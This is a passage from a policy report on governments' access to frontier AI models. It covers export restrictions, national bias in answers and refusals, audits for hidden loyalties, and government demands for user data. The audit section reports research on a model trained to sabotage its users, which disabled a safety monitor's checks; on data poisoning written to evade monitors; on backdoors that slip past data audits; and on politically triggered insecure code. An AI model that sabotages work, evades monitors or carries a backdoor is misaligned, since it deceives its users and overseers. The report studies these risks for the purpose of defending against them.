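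This argument supports some limits on Mythos 5 much better than it supports the June directive. A licence requirement aimed at a few hostile intelligence services would have been a normal use of export law. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Steptoe, called the restriction on all foreigners "highly questionable" and its application to foreigners inside the United States "just absurd". The directive also cut off allied defenders and some of the researchers who could have fixed the jailbreak.

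Chinese open models weaken the argument further. An article in Just Security distinguishes the risk posed by a model's answers from the risk posed by its weights, which let an adversary run and modify the model without restrictions. The American framework covers hosted models, whose developers can monitor and refuse users, but not models whose weights anyone can download. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. Sacks, who had defended the June order, called this "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. The longer Chinese open models stay close behind, the less restrictions on American models keep the capability from spreading, and the more they determine whose models other governments use.

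### Europe and China

The EU can also restrict a frontier model. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them in the European market. The Commission can fine developers that do not comply up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply wherever a developer has its headquarters. The law is public, and developers can appeal to the EU's courts.

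The Commission's power covers a smaller area than Washington's. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, Europeans would lose the model but Indians would keep it. The Commission also cannot make an American developer supply a model that Washington has blocked. Its power therefore gives Europe bargaining power over companies that want to sell there, but no protection against a repeat of what happened in June.

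China has similar power over which models its citizens may use. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must keep its content within official limits, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Regulators can have non-compliant foreign services blocked. These rules help explain why American chatbots are missing from the Chinese market.

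China, home to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, also has powers over exports. Its list of restricted technologies, which companies need a licence to transfer abroad, has included some kinds of AI since 2020. Beijing could use such powers to keep a new model from foreigners, as Washington did. It would have to act before the company published the weights, because it could not recall copies that foreign ministries had already downloaded.

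## Do models answer and refuse evenly across countries?

A government with access to a frontier model still has to find out whether the model serves it as well as it serves other governments. A ministry in Seoul might get a less detailed brief on South Korea's island dispute with Japan than a ministry in Tokyo does, or be refused help that the Tokyo ministry gets. Neither would notice, because each sees only its own conversations.

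### Parties and states

Developers do measure whether their models treat opposing political sides evenly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same request from opposite political sides, for example about Democratic and Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself one of the models tested, graded whether both answers were equally helpful and thorough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97) and xAI's Grok 4 (96), while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. OpenAI had said a month earlier that its own tests found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

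Anthropic's scores mostly cover American politics. The company says it did not assess Claude in international political contexts, so a model could score 97 percent for even-handedness and still argue India's claim to Kashmir better than Pakistan's. Developers rarely publish comparable scores for how evenly their models treat different countries.

Politics in Washington helps explain the difference. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a Trump administration campaign against "woke AI" and accusations by David Sacks that Anthropic was pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, before that campaign, but this pressure gave it a strong reason to advertise the result. No customer as important as the US government seems to have asked for proof of fairness between countries.

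### Where a national tilt can enter

A model can come to favor one country's view without anyone intending it, because it first learns from text that, in each language, reflects the opinions of the people and governments that write in it. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training datasets and showed that extra training on this material can shift a model's answers.

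Developers then pay people to compare answers and train the model towards the ones those people prefer. If most of these raters live in one country, they will prefer an answer about Cyprus that sounds balanced there, even if it would sound partisan in Ankara or Athens. Written rules can have the same effect. Anthropic rewards Claude for matching a list of traits, one of which is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where "reasonable people can disagree", and somebody has to decide whether the ownership of Crimea is such an issue.

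Chinese law restricts what models can say. Measures in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion, endanger national security or undermine national unity. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, summarises these rules and adds that providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. A chatbot that told Chinese users that Taiwan was an independent country would almost certainly break the rule on national unity. If a developer trains one model for all its markets, users in other countries get the same answers and refusals.

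The American rule is narrower. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", and it names diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as a threat to reliable AI. Because the order covers only government purchases, a developer could comply by making a separate version for federal agencies. The order is also aimed at ideology within the United States, so a model that took Washington's side in every trade dispute with Brussels might not violate it.

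Customers can add their own bias through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. Companies that build products on Claude don't have to follow its standards for political balance, as long as they obey the usage policy.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) presented models with disputes between two countries and recorded whose side they took. When prompted in French under a condition labelled "Chinese patriot", OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sided with China in 100 percent of disputes between Britain and China, compared with 94.7 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 84.2 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Adding an instruction to avoid bias left GPT-4o mini at 100 percent and lowered Llama to 73.7 percent. When the researchers swapped the two countries' positions, GPT-4o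 mini's answers split almost evenly, so it was responding partly to the countries' names and partly to the positions they held. Because the models had been given a patriotic role, these figures don't show which side each would take without one. They do suggest that one line of instructions can affect a model's answers more than its maker's nationality does.

### Versions for governments

Some differences are deliberate. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national-security agencies, and said that they refused less when working with classified material. Its usage policy already allowed exceptions for selected government agencies, for example to analyse foreign intelligence. One sensible reason is that an ordinary model may refuse to work with a document marked "secret" because a member of the public who has one has probably stolen it, whereas intelligence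 analysts handle such documents every day.

An equal-treatment rule would let comparable governments buy the same version, but Anthropic presented Claude Gov as a product exclusively for American customers. If France's intelligence service uses the standard model, it may therefore get refusals where its American counterpart gets answers, even though neither model treats the two countries differently when a prompt mentions them. Contracts also limit military use, separately from what the model has learned to refuse.

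OpenAI's programme for governments offers each partner a ChatGPT adapted to local laws and values. Two countries with a border dispute could each get a version that accepts their own government's map. OpenAI would then be treating the two governments alike while giving their citizens different answers about where the border lies.

### Asking in another language

Models can answer the same question differently in different languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models from the United States, France and China, in Chinese and in English. Fifteen were inconsistent between the two languages. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 got perfect scores in both, while all the Chinese models failed, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in each language. Several Western models did worse in Chinese than in English, and the researchers think Chinese-language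 training data may be the cause.

A "perfect" score on this test means agreement with the benchmark's view of Taiwan, which Beijing rejects. Inconsistency between languages is therefore better evidence of a problem than the scores, since readers in Beijing and Taipei could both accept that a model should give the same answer in every language. But the test has only ten questions, so one changed answer moves a model's score by ten points.

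The side a model takes also depends on the dispute and the language of the question. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) asked about four East Asian disputes, including the islands that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima, in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. Models often favoured Korea when asked in Korean, favoured China less consistently when asked in Chinese, and rarely favoured Japan when asked in Japanese. The study's American model tended to favour Japan, while its Japanese model showed no clear bias. Open questions, the kind that most people type, produced the most neutral or non-committal replies, so a multiple-choice test may force a model to take a side that it would avoid in ordinary use.

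Chupilkin ran the broadest test of how the language of a question affects the answer. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, ten with a pro-Russian framing and ten with a pro-Ukrainian one. Each model rated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 scores. The balance is the average agreement with one set minus the average agreement with the other, on a scale from −100 to 100.

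The answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts: 70 points in Ukrainian, 54 in Swedish, 45 in Russian, 43 in Mandarin and 27 in Sango, which is spoken in the Central African Republic. When Chupilkin matched languages to the countries where they are official, the differences resembled political differences between those countries. Among 41 donor countries, those whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to have given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation with public opinion of Russia was 0.57 across 35 countries, and with votes at the United Nations 0.38 across 183.

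Propaganda in the training data could explain the pattern, but Chupilkin did not trace any text from its source to an answer. The weakest results could also come from poor comprehension of Sango. Models have seen little text in the language and may give middling scores to statements they only partly comprehend, which would look like weaker support for Ukraine. Chupilkin also did not measure whether the answers change anyone's mind.

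His results also show why equal agreement with each side would be a poor standard for neutrality between states. Russia invaded Ukraine, and giving both sides' statements the same score would not reflect that. A fairer standard is that a Swede and a Mandarin speaker get the same assessment, whatever it is, and all three American models fell short of it.

### Advice to rival states

A model might also give one government bolder advice than another in the same crisis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested this with the data company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 scenarios on military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, with placeholders for the countries' names. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and must decide whether to accept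 its neighbour's refusal to renegotiate or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers filled the placeholders with pairs such as India and Pakistan, in both orders, producing 66,473 questions for seven models.

When the choice was between force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The results were largely the same when the analysis included only scenarios that applied to all five countries.

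CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* added DeepSeek-V3 and reported that every model, Chinese or American, gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. Its figures put DeepSeek level with Gemini and a small Llama model, both American, so the maker's nationality does not explain the "troubling tendency" towards escalation that the article warns of in Chinese models. The 2026 version of the benchmark by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, also lists two Chinese and two American models among its eight as the more escalatory.

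It isn't clear whom this tilt helps. CSIS worries that it could push American analysts towards aggressive choices, while a Chinese official might object that the models keep recommending that America attack. The models could also be predicting what each country would do, having learned from their training data that the United States and Britain use force abroad more often. Jensen and colleagues accept that their scenarios have no objectively correct answers, and they tested only in English. The models in the original study date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the models governments can buy now.

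The benchmark also recorded refusals, which developers seldom break down by country. Refusals were rare, and the highest rate was just over 4 percent, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet advising Russia. But the crises were imaginary, and a model might refuse much more often if a real ministry asked for help with a real operation.

### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports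 that this part of the evaluation used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The underlying rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives them as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones because the questions had changed. The gap between Chinese and English could reflect censorship aimed mainly at the developer's home market, Chinese-language training data, or both,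 and the test cannot separate the two.

CAISI's results are good evidence that DeepSeek and Kimi lean towards Beijing on questions about China, but they do not show that American models are neutral. CAISI counted only Chinese government narratives, so an American model that repeated Washington's line on Iraq or Cuba would have lost no points. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the outcome. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the DeepSeek results, he said they made it clear that "American AI dominates".

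CrowdStrike looked for political effects in non-political work. It gave the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 fifty programming tasks and changed only a phrase in the system prompt identifying who the code was for, such as a financial institution or an organisation based in Taiwan. With 121 versions of the phrase and five attempts at each combination of task and phrase, it sent 30,250 prompts to every model it tested. Another model graded the code for security flaws and was 91 percent accurate on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

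CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 percent of cases when the prompt had no politically sensitive phrase, and in 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45 percent of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote the code. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without DeepSeek's app, so the refusals came from the model and not from a separate filter. In some cases the model planned a full answer in its written reasoning and then declined to give it.

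The researchers do not know the cause, but they doubt that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for Tibetans. They guess that training it to follow the party line also taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected the code it writes. The Tibet figure is the most striking of 121 combinations, and some variation would appear by chance, although CrowdStrike says several of the differences were statistically significant. CrowdStrike sells security software and reported in detail on only a few models, so its results do not show that Western models have no trigger words, and the company says other models may have similar biases.

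The result is more worrying for a buyer than a slanted answer about Tiananmen Square, because an official can recognise propaganda by reading it, while one extra flaw in every dozen programs looks like chance.

### A paired test, worked through

Any government with an ordinary account could run a version of these tests. Suppose state B suspects that a model refuses its requests more readily than those of its rival, state A. B's testers write 200 requests with blanks for the names of the two countries. Some are mild, such as summarising the other country's naval strategy. Others are serious, such as searching the other country's published grid software for flaws. The testers send every request twice, once with A asking about B and once with B asking about A, and change nothing else. Suppose the results are these:

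| | Model answers B | Model refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Model answers A** | 60 requests | 50 requests |
| **Model refuses A** | 10 requests | 80 requests |

The model refused the B version of 130 of the 200 requests (65 percent) and the A version of 90 (45 percent), a refusal gap of 20 percentage points against B. It treated both states alike on 140 requests, so the gap comes entirely from the other 60, of which it refused 50 only for B and 10 only for A. An even-handed model would split those 60 roughly in half, and a split of 50 to 10 would happen by chance less than once in a million tries. With 200 requests, the margin of error on the gap is about 7 points either way. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the testers would do better to send each version several times, as CrowdStrike did, and average the results.

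An overall refusal rate can hide differences between countries. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 percent of requests in its test of American politics, but the same average could come from refusing one side 6 percent of the time and the other side never.

A gap does not by itself prove unfairness, because the two states may be in different positions. B could check how much its name matters by repeating the test with the same facts and invented countries. A model that helped every state attack every other would have a gap of zero, so a zero gap doesn't prove good conduct.

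Counting refusals also misses differences between the answers themselves. To catch the kind of difference that CrowdStrike found, experts should grade the 60 pairs of answers that both states received, without knowing which state had asked. The testers should then repeat the test in both countries' languages. Even so, B's testers can only use the model that B can buy, so if A's army has a special version that refuses less, they will not find it.

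### Could a buyer find a hidden loyalty?

The paired test detects a bias that appears whenever a country is named, but it might miss a hidden loyalty that affects only a few important tasks. CrowdStrike's researchers found their effect because they could guess which words were sensitive in Beijing. A buyer looking for a hidden loyalty might not know what to test.

Auditors can catch crude cases. Researchers at Anthropic examined a model trained to sabotage its users' work and found plain evidence in the transcripts. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, the model disabled the monitor's checks. In another transcript, its written reasoning referred to a hidden goal to sabotage the company. The researchers say the main limitation of their work is its focus on overt sabotage, which leaves subtler underperformance for later. B is worried about a subtler case, in which a model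 leaves a few flaws in the power grid off its list.

Examining a model's internal activity may reveal more than reading its answers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *emergent misalignment evident in activations at low*, describes models trained on different proportions of bad medical advice. Signs of the resulting misbehaviour appeared in the models' internal activity when 5 percent of the data was bad, but the best tests of their answers began to flag a problem only at 50 percent or more. This is one person's experiment, and bad medical advice may leave clearer traces than a preference for one country. The method also requires the model's weights, so a government could use it on an open-weight model but not on a hosted one.

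That leaves screening the training data, by the developer or someone else, for material that would teach a model the wrong loyalties. Two recent experiments give reasons not to rely on this alone. In one, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave but still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The researchers deliberately gave it an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences besides screening. But an intelligence service that had infiltrated a developer, or had its cooperation, might well get the same chance to practise.

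Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that screening can fail even when an auditor tests how the data affects a model. Some of their poisoned datasets had little effect by themselves, but created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, once the researchers added harmless data. An auditor who trained a test model on the suspicious batch alone could therefore judge it safe even though the finished model would have a backdoor. The researchers showed this in two small language models and an image classifier, and nobody has shown that it works the same way at frontier scale. The results still make it fairly clear that an audit has to cover the finished model and all the data used to train it, and a foreign buyer usually sees neither.

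None of these experiments involved loyalty to a state, so they do not show how likely an audit would be to detect it. A buyer can rule out the crudest forms of such loyalty but has no good way to rule out the others.

For some tasks, B could protect itself without settling the question. It could have two models from rival countries, say one American and one Chinese, check the same grid software and compare their lists of flaws. B's engineers could repair a flaw that appears on only one list, though the omission wouldn't prove disloyalty, since models also miss things for innocent reasons. A flaw would stay hidden only if both models omitted it, and their home governments are unlikely to want the same flaws left open. B could use open-weight models to avoid showing its grid software to suppliers in both countries, though those models might be weaker.

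## What happens when a government asks an AI company for user data?

A government that uses a hosted model leaves copies of its questions on the supplier's computers, and other governments can ask the supplier for them. If an official in Seoul pastes a draft defence budget into ChatGPT, OpenAI holds a document that an American court could order it to hand over. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for answering such demands, along with periodic transparency reports on how many they receive and how they respond.

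### An order from the home state

Suppose police in Ohio are investigating a murder and want a suspect's conversations with ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, they submit their legal documents through an online portal. They need at least a subpoena to get the suspect's name, email address and payment records, and prosecutors can often issue one without going to a judge. The conversations require a search warrant, which a judge will grant only if there is probable cause to believe they contain evidence of a crime. The documents must identify the account, the kind of records and the dates they cover. If the police need time to get a warrant, they can ask OpenAI to keep the data for 90 days, and then for another 90.

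OpenAI checks that the order is valid and tells the suspect before disclosing anything, so the suspect can ask a court to block the order. It then hands over only what the warrant specifies. In an emergency, it may disclose data without an order if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

Anthropic has similar rules. It also says that it challenges or rejects demands that are too broad, too vague or legally defective, and that agencies should ask the customer directly where possible. That last rule matters most when the customer is a government, because a South Korean ministry, for example, could claim state immunity in response to an American subpoena, which an American company could not do.

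### Orders that the user never hears about

A user's best protection is being told about the demand, but the government can forbid this. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main American law on such demands, a judge can issue a gag order, which bars a company from telling anyone about a warrant, if disclosure might, for example, lead a suspect to destroy evidence. When Microsoft sued the Justice Department over gag orders in 2016, it had received about 2,600 of them in eighteen months, and roughly two thirds had no end date. Microsoft dropped the case in 2017, after the department told prosecutors to limit most orders to a year. If the leaked terms are accurate, the coded payments in Israel's Nimbus contract would give that one customer a way around such orders.

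The FBI can demand some records without a judge's approval by sending a national security letter. The letter requires a company to hand over a customer's name, address and billing records, but not the content of conversations, and usually forbids the company to disclose that it received the letter. The company can ask a court to review both the demand and the ban on disclosure.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, covers conversations too. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A secret court approves the general rules each year, but no judge approves the individual targets, who numbered about 290,000 in 2024. The agencies send the company a directive, which it can challenge only in the secret court. Yahoo resisted directives under a forerunner of this law and lost in 2008. The government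 threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, and the public did not learn that Yahoo was the company in the case until 2013.

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, U.S. intelligence agencies may not target Americans anywhere or anyone inside the United States. They may target officials of a foreign ministry abroad, who are an obvious source of foreign intelligence. A developer that applies the same policy to all users may therefore still have to treat an official in Seoul differently from one in Ohio.

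### A request from abroad

Suppose prosecutors in Seoul want the conversations of a South Korean fraud suspect. OpenAI's American company serves most users outside Europe, so the prosecutors have to deal with it. OpenAI may accept a foreign order directly "in some cases", but the order must be one that would bind a company in South Korea, and disclosure must be consistent with American law, human-rights norms and OpenAI's own policies. The Ohio police do not have to satisfy South Korean law, even if their suspect lives in Seoul.

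American law generally lets companies give foreign police basic account details but not the content of messages. Congress wrote that rule for telephone and email companies, and it is uncertain whether the rule covers chatbots. A cautious developer would still tell the South Korean prosecutors to use their country's mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, under which each country gathers evidence for the other. The South Korean government would send a request to the US Justice Department, whose lawyers would review it and ask an American judge for a warrant.

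In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfill foreign requests for evidence under mutual legal assistance treaties. If it still takes that long, the evidence may be gone before a request is fulfilled, because OpenAI's two preservation periods total only 180 days.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

American prosecutors have not always wanted to use treaties either. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug case. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States, but the emails were in Dublin, and it argued that an American warrant did not reach Ireland. An appeals court agreed in July 2016. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but the next month Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which settled the question, and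 the court dismissed the case.

The act obliges companies under American jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Microsoft supported the act, although it had spent more than four years fighting the warrant. Part of the appeal was that the act also lets the United States make agreements with governments whose protections for privacy and civil liberties it considers robust. Police in those countries can then send orders to American companies without involving an American judge. At the start of 2026, only Britain and Australia had such agreements in force. A developer could therefore answer a British request in days and a South Korean one in ten months while following the same policy for both.

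The agreements also affect a company's right to object to an American order. If the user is a foreigner living abroad, the company can ask a judge to cancel the order when obeying it would risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement. If the conflict is with the law of a country without an agreement, a judge may still weigh that law, but Congress gave companies no express right to ask for cancellation on that ground.

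### Europe's contrary rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may forbid a company to hand over data that the CLOUD Act requires it to disclose. Under article 48, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data has legal force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Unless the company has another legal ground for the transfer, it can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for complying with the order, while refusing could put it in contempt of an American court.

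OpenAI reduces the conflict by serving users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through OpenAI Ireland and telling police from other countries to request those users' data through the Irish authorities. On paper, the FBI has to follow the same procedure as prosecutors in Seoul. But if the American parent company controls the data, an American court could order it to produce them, regardless of OpenAI's policy.

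On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked him whether he could guarantee, under oath, that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened and that Microsoft resists demands that have no legal basis. The admission is easier to believe because it went against Microsoft's commercial interest, as the company had been promoting its European data centres to customers worried about this.

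### What the companies count

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the outcomes of requests up to the end of 2025. These are the figures for July to December of that year:

| | Requests received | Answered with data | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: account details | 224 | 146 | 65% |
| OpenAI: conversations and files | 75 | 62 | 83% |
| OpenAI: emergencies | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Anthropic: account details | 20 | 7 | 35% |
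| Anthropic: conversations | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Anthropic: emergencies | 0 | 0 | – |

OpenAI disclosed data from up to 392 accounts. The requests Anthropic received concerned up to 63 accounts, and it also received seven requests to preserve data. Anthropic's rates are based on too few cases to mean much.

Government requests for user data are growing quickly. OpenAI counted 71 in the second half of 2024 and 309 in the second half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026: 620 for account details, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. The page does not give the outcomes of these requests. Anthropic updated its own page in July 2026 with half-year figures for banned accounts, but its latest report on government requests still covered 2025.

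AI companies receive few government requests for user data compared with older technology companies. Around 2020, Google received about 100,000 requests every six months and Microsoft about 25,000. Google produced some data in roughly three-quarters of cases, while Microsoft disclosed the content of messages or files in about one in twenty. OpenAI disclosed content in one in five cases in late 2025, which suggests that police who approach an AI developer more often want what a user wrote.

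Google and Microsoft break down their figures by country, but OpenAI and Anthropic report only totals. The two AI developers could publish a breakdown too. In Europe, the EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies to count official orders by the member state that issued them, and OpenAI's Irish subsidiary publishes a report under that law. Without a breakdown, an official in Seoul cannot tell from OpenAI's report whether the company has ever answered a South Korean request.

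### Why a lower rate may not mean worse treatment

A breakdown by country would still be easy to misread. In the San Bernardino case, the US Justice Department pointed out that Apple had produced data for 74 percent of China's requests, as though this proved favouritism. A developer that received 100 requests each from states A, B and C and applied the same rule to all of them could still produce data at different rates, because more of one state's requests might have the right legal papers.

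| | Proper requests answered | Defective requests answered | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State A** | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45% |
| **State B** | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 17% |
| **State C** | 45 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 45% |

The developer treated A and B identically, answering 80 percent of proper requests and 10 percent of defective ones from each. B's overall rate is far below A's because a larger share of B's requests were defective. C has the same overall rate as A, but the developer answered only half of C's proper requests.

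Counting rules can also change the success rate. Apple counts a rejected request and its corrected version as two requests. If a police force sends a faulty request, fixes it and gets all the data it asked for, its success rate is 50 percent.

A useful report on government data requests would separate them by country, type and reason for refusal. Even then, labeling a request "defective" could hide unequal treatment. A South Korean order, for example, may be valid in South Korea and fail only because an American company has to judge it by American law.

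### What the counts leave out

American law allows OpenAI and Anthropic to report secret American orders only in ranges that start at zero. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 national security letters and foreign-intelligence orders in the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic, which publishes its range a year late, received between 0 and 99 in 2024. These ranges rule out mass collection through these orders, since those sent to OpenAI affected fewer than 250 accounts. They don't show which countries the users came from. Neither company gives a range for secret orders from other governments, such as the notice that Britain served on Apple.

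Most of what the companies pass on is reports of child sexual abuse material, which American law requires them to make without any government request. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that forwards them to police around the world. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Few people would object to these reports, but they give an American organisation a role in what police elsewhere learn about their own citizens.

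Developers also share what they learn about hostile governments. Nimmo (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, explains that OpenAI bans accounts that break its rules and, where appropriate, shares "insights with partners". It sometimes publishes its findings too. In February 2026 it described the requests of a user with links to Chinese law enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user had wanted to discredit Japan's prime minister and had asked for help editing status reports on other covert campaigns. OpenAI had also exposed an Israeli marketing firm in 2024, so it does not single out America's adversaries. But it seems less likely to publish the prompts of an American agency that ran a similar campaign.

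Informal contact leaves even less of a record. Anthropic has promised staff for joint research with the US government, and if those staff discuss a user with officials, the conversation will not appear in any count of legal demands.

A company cannot disclose data it never kept, but safety monitoring depends on keeping some. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a rule that it would keep customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. If an American agency sent a preservation request on the last of those days and renewed it once, Anthropic could end up keeping a prompt for seven months.

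Courts can also make a company keep data longer. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The order lasted until September. OpenAI objected but had to comply, so a private lawsuit in its home country overrode its promise to delete data.

### Referrals to the police

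Developers sometimes give user conversations to the police without waiting for a request. OpenAI disclosed in a 2025 blog post that when users seem to intend harm to others, human reviewers may read their conversations and pass them on to the authorities (described in heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*).

In February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged the account for violating its policies, but had not told the police. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, cites a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that the shooter's posts included scenarios of gun violence. According to The Logic, staff discussed the case and decided there was no credible and immediate threat.

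After killings in British Columbia, Canadian ministers threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its procedures (Osman, 2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, replied in a letter to the minister for AI that the company had already loosened its reporting criteria, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would report the shooter's first account if it found it now. She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the shooter's name.

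Altman apologised in April, but Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* complained that OpenAI's next post on safety did not mention Tumbler Ridge. British Columbia hired lawyers in Vancouver and California to take legal action against the company, according to Global News' *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. In September, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that the province wanted federal criminal law to hold AI to account. By then, media reports had suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, notes that Prime Minister Mark Carney promised action that autumn but did not make clear whether he meant a new law.

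Critics disagree about who should set the threshold. Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, objects that American companies made these decisions alone, with no Canadian regulator able to examine them. A bill the government introduced in June would require chatbot companies to have protocols for crises involving violence, according to insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Calgary legal group, warns that such measures would put Canadians' private conversations with AI under state surveillance (JCCF, 2026).

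Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told CKOM that a legal threshold for disclosing user data would probably not differ much from the one OpenAI said it already had. Canada's privacy law already lets companies disclose data in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported* argues that legislators wrote this exception for clear-cut crises, not for the uncertain warning signs in a chat.

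In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI promises to notify law enforcement of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" and mentions no differences between countries. But two months earlier, O'Leary had promised to keep refining its criteria for notifying police in light of "the Canadian context" and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Canada got these commitments after a massacre and a threat of legislation. A smaller country with the same concerns would have had less bargaining power.

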